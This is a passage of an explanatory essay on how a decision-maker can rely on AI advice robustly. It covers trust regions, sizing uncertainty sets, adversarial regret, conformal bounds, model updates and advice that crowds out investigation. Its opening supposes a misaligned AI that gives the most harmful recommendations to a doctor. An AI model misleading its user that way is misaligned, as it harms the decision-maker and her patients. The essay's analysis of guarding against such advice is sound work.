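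The mistake in the last row is as large as the other two, but it doesn't change what she does. Only mistakes that put her on the wrong side of 0.6 matter, and they do little harm if the truth is near 0.6. Someone who believes 0.61 when the truth is 0.59 risks losing only 0.05.

The loss of 0.5 also assumes the most harmful kind of misaligned AI. If the misaligned AI instead recommended acting every time, she would end up 1 above her baseline.

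A trust region leaves more room for error than taking every report at face value. The doctor who designs hers for an alignment probability of 0.75 is right for 80.2% of patients if the AI is truthful and for at least 66.1% if it isn't. Averaged over both possibilities, she does no worse than her 75% baseline as long as the true probability is above about 0.63. At 0.5, she could fall 1.9 percentage points below it. A doctor who took every report at face value would need a true probability of about 0.86 to be sure of matching the baseline, and at 0.5 she could fall almost 21 points below it.

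### How large the set should be

People often use 95% confidence sets by convention. The resulting losses can be lopsided, as the two-confidence example shows. Suppose the decision-maker, who is right in 55% of her unsure cases, tests the AI on 100 such cases. The AI must get at least 64 right for her to conclude with 95% confidence that it is at least as accurate as she is.

If she uses that standard, the risk of deferring to a worse AI lowers her expected accuracy in unsure cases by less than 0.04 percentage points, whatever the AI's true accuracy. The risk of ignoring a better AI can make her miss an expected gain of about 4.4 points, because an AI that is right 62% or 63% of the time will usually fail the test. If she instead defers whenever the AI gets more than 55 right, the expected loss or missed gain is at most 1 point. The 95% standard makes sense only if she minds losing a point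 far more than missing the chance to gain one.

Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, tested uncertainty sets of different sizes in a problem with many linked decisions. Every month, a manager decides whether to maintain each bus in a fleet or replace its engine. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, and he doesn't know the probabilities of low, medium or high mileage in the coming months. He estimates them from past data, then builds an uncertainty set of every distribution that the data don't reject at a confidence level ω. At ω = 0, the set contains only the estimate, so he acts as if it were correct, and at ω = 1 it contains every possible distribution. For a given ω, the permitted distance from the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of observations.

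The data came from 37 real buses, with an average of 55 observations for each level of mileage. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the costs above their estimated values, because otherwise mileage would have made little difference to the decisions.

They first measured the harm from a set that is too narrow. If the true distribution was the worst one in the 95% set, the manager who trusted the estimate did about 14% worse than he expected. But a robust rule did better than trusting the estimate only when the estimate was quite wrong. For the rule based on a 50% set, the truth had to be at least as bad as the worst distribution in a 20% set. For the rule based on a 95% set, it had to be at least as bad as the worst distribution in a 50% set. That should be fairly uncommon, since a 50% set contains the truth about half the time and most of the distributions outside it are less harmful than the worst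 one inside it.

To find the best size, they then simulated the whole process from the beginning:

1. They laid a grid over the possible distributions of mileage and treated each point in turn as the truth.
2. At each point, they drew 100 samples of 55 observations.
3. For each sample, they computed the robust rule for values of ω from 0 to 1 and simulated how well it performed under the truth.
4. They averaged the results over the 100 samples and compared the values of ω across the grid.

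| Criterion for comparing sizes | Best ω |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-case performance | 0.36 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.1 |
| Highest average performance with a uniform prior | 0 |

Even someone who cared only about the worst case should therefore have used a set much smaller than the usual 95% one. The manager already prepares for the worst distribution in his set, but the worst case for a rule also depends on the data he will see. If the truth is very bad, the samples will usually show it, and he will respond even with a small set. In the extreme case where high mileage is certain, every observation shows high mileage, so trusting the estimate works as well as any robust rule.

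The particular values of ω probably don't carry over to other problems. The buses' costs were partly artificial. The rules also allowed the worst distribution to vary with mileage, although the simulation used the same distribution at every mileage level. This makes the set more pessimistic than its confidence level suggests, which may be one reason small values of ω did well.

In their simpler example, someone draws 50 balls from an urn and guesses the share of black balls, with a penalty equal to the squared error. Her guess is a weighted average of the share in her sample and one half. The best weight on the sample is about 0.87 under maxmin and 0.96 for a Bayesian with a uniform prior. The same calculation applies to estimating an AI's accuracy from 50 checked answers. If 40 are right, the maxmin estimate is 76% and the Bayesian estimate is 79%, so the choice of criterion matters little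 here.

### Where the set is and what shape it has

Widening a set that is centred in the wrong place can remove the guaranteed gain. Suppose an old benchmark suggests that an AI is right 50% of the time, but it is right 65% of the time on cases where the decision-maker is unsure. A range centred on 50% must extend from 35% to 65% to include the truth, and under maxmin she would then ignore the AI. A range from 58% to 68% also includes the truth, and it guarantees her a gain. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, address this problem for sets built around a statistical model that may be wrong. They centre the set on an estimate that is less sensitive to errors in the model, so the set doesn't have to be as wide. They report that this gave better results on new data than other methods did in problems about stocking goods and choosing investments.

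Two sets can also contain the truth equally often and lead to different losses. In an example from *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, three sets of different shapes all contain the outcome 85% of the time, but the one shaped to exclude the highest-loss outcomes has a lower worst-case loss. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example where a decision that is robust for one set is less robust for another set than a decision that trusts the data. Preparing for the wrong kind of error may therefore leave a person more exposed than not preparing at all.

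The best size may also differ from case to case. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes an investment system that learns how much error to allow for in its predictions under current market conditions. Its sets contained the outcome at a high rate and were smaller on average than those of a method that used one size throughout, but its investment results were only competitive with those of the strongest such method. The equivalent for someone taking advice from an AI would be a separate minimum accuracy for each type of question.

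### When no size is credible

Many AI predictions are usually accurate but have no useful bound on their error. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, call such predictions "wild". A set of possible values wide enough to be sure to contain the truth would be useless, and a narrower one guarantees nothing if the truth lies outside it. They argue that minimax regret doesn't solve this, because it gives so much weight to missed opportunities that it can offer less protection than trusting the prediction.

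They propose choosing a single decision that does reasonably well for every set size. For each size, they take the decision's worst-case loss and subtract the lowest worst-case loss available to someone who knew that size was right. They call the difference adversarial regret and limit it across all sizes.

The forecasting example shows how this works. Suppose the decision-maker knows that s is at most 0.6, but the right minimum could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. Someone who knew the minimum would use the robust coefficient for it, or ignore the AI if the minimum was 0.2 or lower. By using a coefficient of 0.174, the decision-maker never falls more than 0.063 short of what that person could guarantee:

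| Coefficient | Change in error if s = 0.1 | Change in error if s = 0.6 | Largest adversarial regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.174 |
| 0.109 | +0.033 | −0.076 | 0.098 |
| 0.174 | +0.063 | −0.111 | 0.063 |

Like the bounds for algorithms with predictions, this approach limits her loss but doesn't guarantee a gain. With a coefficient of 0.174, she risks almost twice the loss of the cautious rule at s = 0.1. The approach suits someone who can't defend any particular minimum but doesn't want to ignore the AI.

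If she has past cases with known outcomes, she can measure both kinds of error directly. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, study sets of possible outcomes instead of joint distributions, but the trade-off is the same. For each size of set, they estimate how often the outcome falls outside it and how much the robust decision costs compared with the best decision in hindsight. Their upper bound on either quantity is close to an ordinary average. It treats the next case as if it had the largest possible loss:

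(sum of losses in n past cases + largest possible loss) / (n + 1).

If a set missed the outcome in 4 of 99 past cases, the bound on its chance of missing the next outcome is (4 + 1) / 100, or 5%. If the average regret across all 99 cases was 0.10 and the largest possible regret is 1, the bound on expected regret is 0.109. The decision-maker can calculate both bounds for sets of several sizes and choose the trade-off she prefers. She then needs to recalculate them for her chosen size on fresh cases, because that size may have looked best in the first sample by chance.

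### When the model or the cases change

Zhou and Zhu's bounds hold only if the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This condition fails if a developer updates the AI after the test or if people start asking it different questions. Suppose a set misses the outcome in 5% of cases like those tested but in 40% of cases of a new kind. If a fifth of future cases are of the new kind, the set will miss 12% of outcomes. Testing more cases of the old kind would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

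An update can void the guarantee even if the AI stays just as accurate. In the forecasting example, suppose s remains at 0.3, but the new version's forecasts resemble the decision-maker's more closely, so their covariance with hers rises from 0.2 to 0.35. If she keeps using the old rule, her mean squared error is 0.020 above the baseline. She can detect this change without waiting for outcomes by giving the new version questions she has already answered and comparing its forecasts with hers. A fall in s is harder to detect because she needs to know the outcomes.

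An organisation can keep using the version it tested, or repeat the test after every update. Neither protects it if the cases change. It can also keep comparing the AI's answers with the outcomes. One scoring rule does this by starting with a weight of 0.1 on the AI and adjusting it by 10% after each disagreement. That rule's guarantee holds however the AI changes, but it applies to the total over all cases, not separately to those after the change. Suppose the AI is right in 60 disagreements in a row, and then an update makes it wrong in every one. The decision-maker gains about 36 right answers on average before the update, then loses about 27 of them before the two weights are equal again. She is still ahead of her baseline overall, but people affected only by the later decisions do not benefit from the earlier gains.

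### Advice that displaces investigation

Most of the rules also assume that the decision-maker's own information stays the same when she starts using the AI. That information often changes, because she can decide how much to investigate after seeing the advice.

Suppose a doctor must choose between two equally likely diagnoses. A correct diagnosis is worth 1, and she subtracts 0.3 for the time and effort of a test that settles the question. Without an AI, she runs the test, because 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 is better than the 0.5 she would get by guessing. She is then always right. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, she skips the test, since 0.8 is better than 0.7. She is better off by her own measure, but a fifth of her patients now get the wrong diagnosis.

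Skipping the test is a sensible saving if the hospital pays for it and has weighed its price correctly, but patients are worse off if the doctor skips it to save herself effort.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, work out when advice can have this effect on someone who makes no errors of reasoning. They call the payoff from the final action gross utility, and that payoff minus the cost of investigation net utility. In their model, the decision-maker chooses how much to investigate to maximise net utility, and they examine what happens to gross utility. She can get any amount and kind of information, at a cost equal to the expected fall in her uncertainty. The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely.

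Their condition for harm concerns a function that gives, for each belief she might hold before investigating, the gross utility she will end up with. AI advice can lower her expected gross utility only if this function isn't convex, and in that case some advice with only two possible messages will lower it. Advice moves her from her initial belief to one of several new ones, whose average is the initial belief. If the function is convex, its average value over the new beliefs is never below its value at the initial belief. If it isn't convex, some pair of beliefs has a lower average value than the belief between them, and an AI's advice could move her from that belief to one or the other of the pair.

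With two states, AI advice never causes harm in their model, whatever the actions and payoffs. Suppose a person wants to answer a yes-or-no question and thinks it worth investigating until she is 90% sure either way. If the AI raises her confidence in "yes" from 50% to 70%, she still investigates until it reaches 90% or 10%, so she ends up just as accurate. If the AI makes her more than 90% sure of either answer, she stops at once and is more accurate than she would have been without it.

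The doctor's test is an exception because she must buy all of it or none. If she could buy part of it at a proportionate price, as the model assumes, the AI wouldn't make her less accurate. The two-state result is therefore less reassuring for a hospital that offers one standard test at a fixed price.

With three states, harm can occur even when the decision maker can buy any amount of information. In Chen and colleagues' example, 10% of patients have a severe illness, 30% have a mild one and 60% have a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Treatment is worth 3, 1 and −3 to these groups respectively, and going untreated is worth 0. The AI identifies the severe cases perfectly but doesn't distinguish between the other two groups.

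| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gross utility | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of investigation | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net utility | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without the AI, investigating is worthwhile, and it also finds some of the mild cases. Once the AI has picked out the severe cases, finding the mild ones is no longer worth the effort, so she treats only the severe ones. Gross utility falls by 17.6%, even though the AI is never wrong and she responds to it correctly.

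In this example her net utility rises, as it always does when Shannon entropy measures the cost. Chen and colleagues also give an example with a different measure of uncertainty in which both gross and net utility fall. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the advice changes only her beliefs. In their model, the cost of an investigation depends on her beliefs when she starts, so advice can also raise the cost of the same investigation.

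The harm can be small. Chen and colleagues also consider sorting cases into categories, with Shannon entropy as the cost. Advice can't lower gross utility if every category is equally important or if there are only three. In their example, there are three serious categories worth 30 each and a routine one worth 5. A message that a case is probably routine leads the decision-maker to spend less effort telling the serious categories apart, which lowers gross utility, but only by 0.6%.

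Better advice does not necessarily solve the problem. Whenever some advice lowers gross utility, Chen and colleagues can construct a series of increasingly informative signals along which gross utility first falls and then rises. In the doctor's case, the drop is sudden. If the AI is right less than 70% of the time, she still runs the test and is always right. Once the AI is right slightly more than 70% of the time, she stops testing and is right only as often as the AI, so she regains her original accuracy only if the AI is perfect. Advice that is easier to understand can have a similar effect, because she more readily uses it instead of investigating herself.

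People may also neglect their own information for reasons unrelated to effort. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) studies experts who would rather share the blame for a mistake with an AI than be wrong alone. Suppose "no" is the right answer to 60% of questions, an expert's own evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, and being wrong alone is three times as bad for her as being wrong together with the AI. By the paper's formulas, she combines her evidence with the AI's advice while the AI's accuracy is below 75%. Once it passes 75%, she copies the AI on every question, and her own accuracy drops from 81% to 75%.

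A small decline in her own work can cancel a guaranteed gain. In the two-confidence example, the guarantee of 75% accuracy with an AI that is right at least 60% of the time assumed she was right in 90% of her confident cases. If she prepares less carefully because she can consult an AI, and is right in only 80% of them, her accuracy could be as low as 70%. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, she falls below her baseline of 72.5% if her accuracy in confident cases drops by more than 5 points.

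If she records her answer before she sees the AI's, a particular recommendation can't cut her investigation short, but she may still investigate less because she knows that one is coming. Chen and colleagues suggest that organisations track follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records as well as final decisions. An organisation could also withhold the AI's advice in a random sample of cases and compare her accuracy in those cases with her accuracy before it introduced the system.
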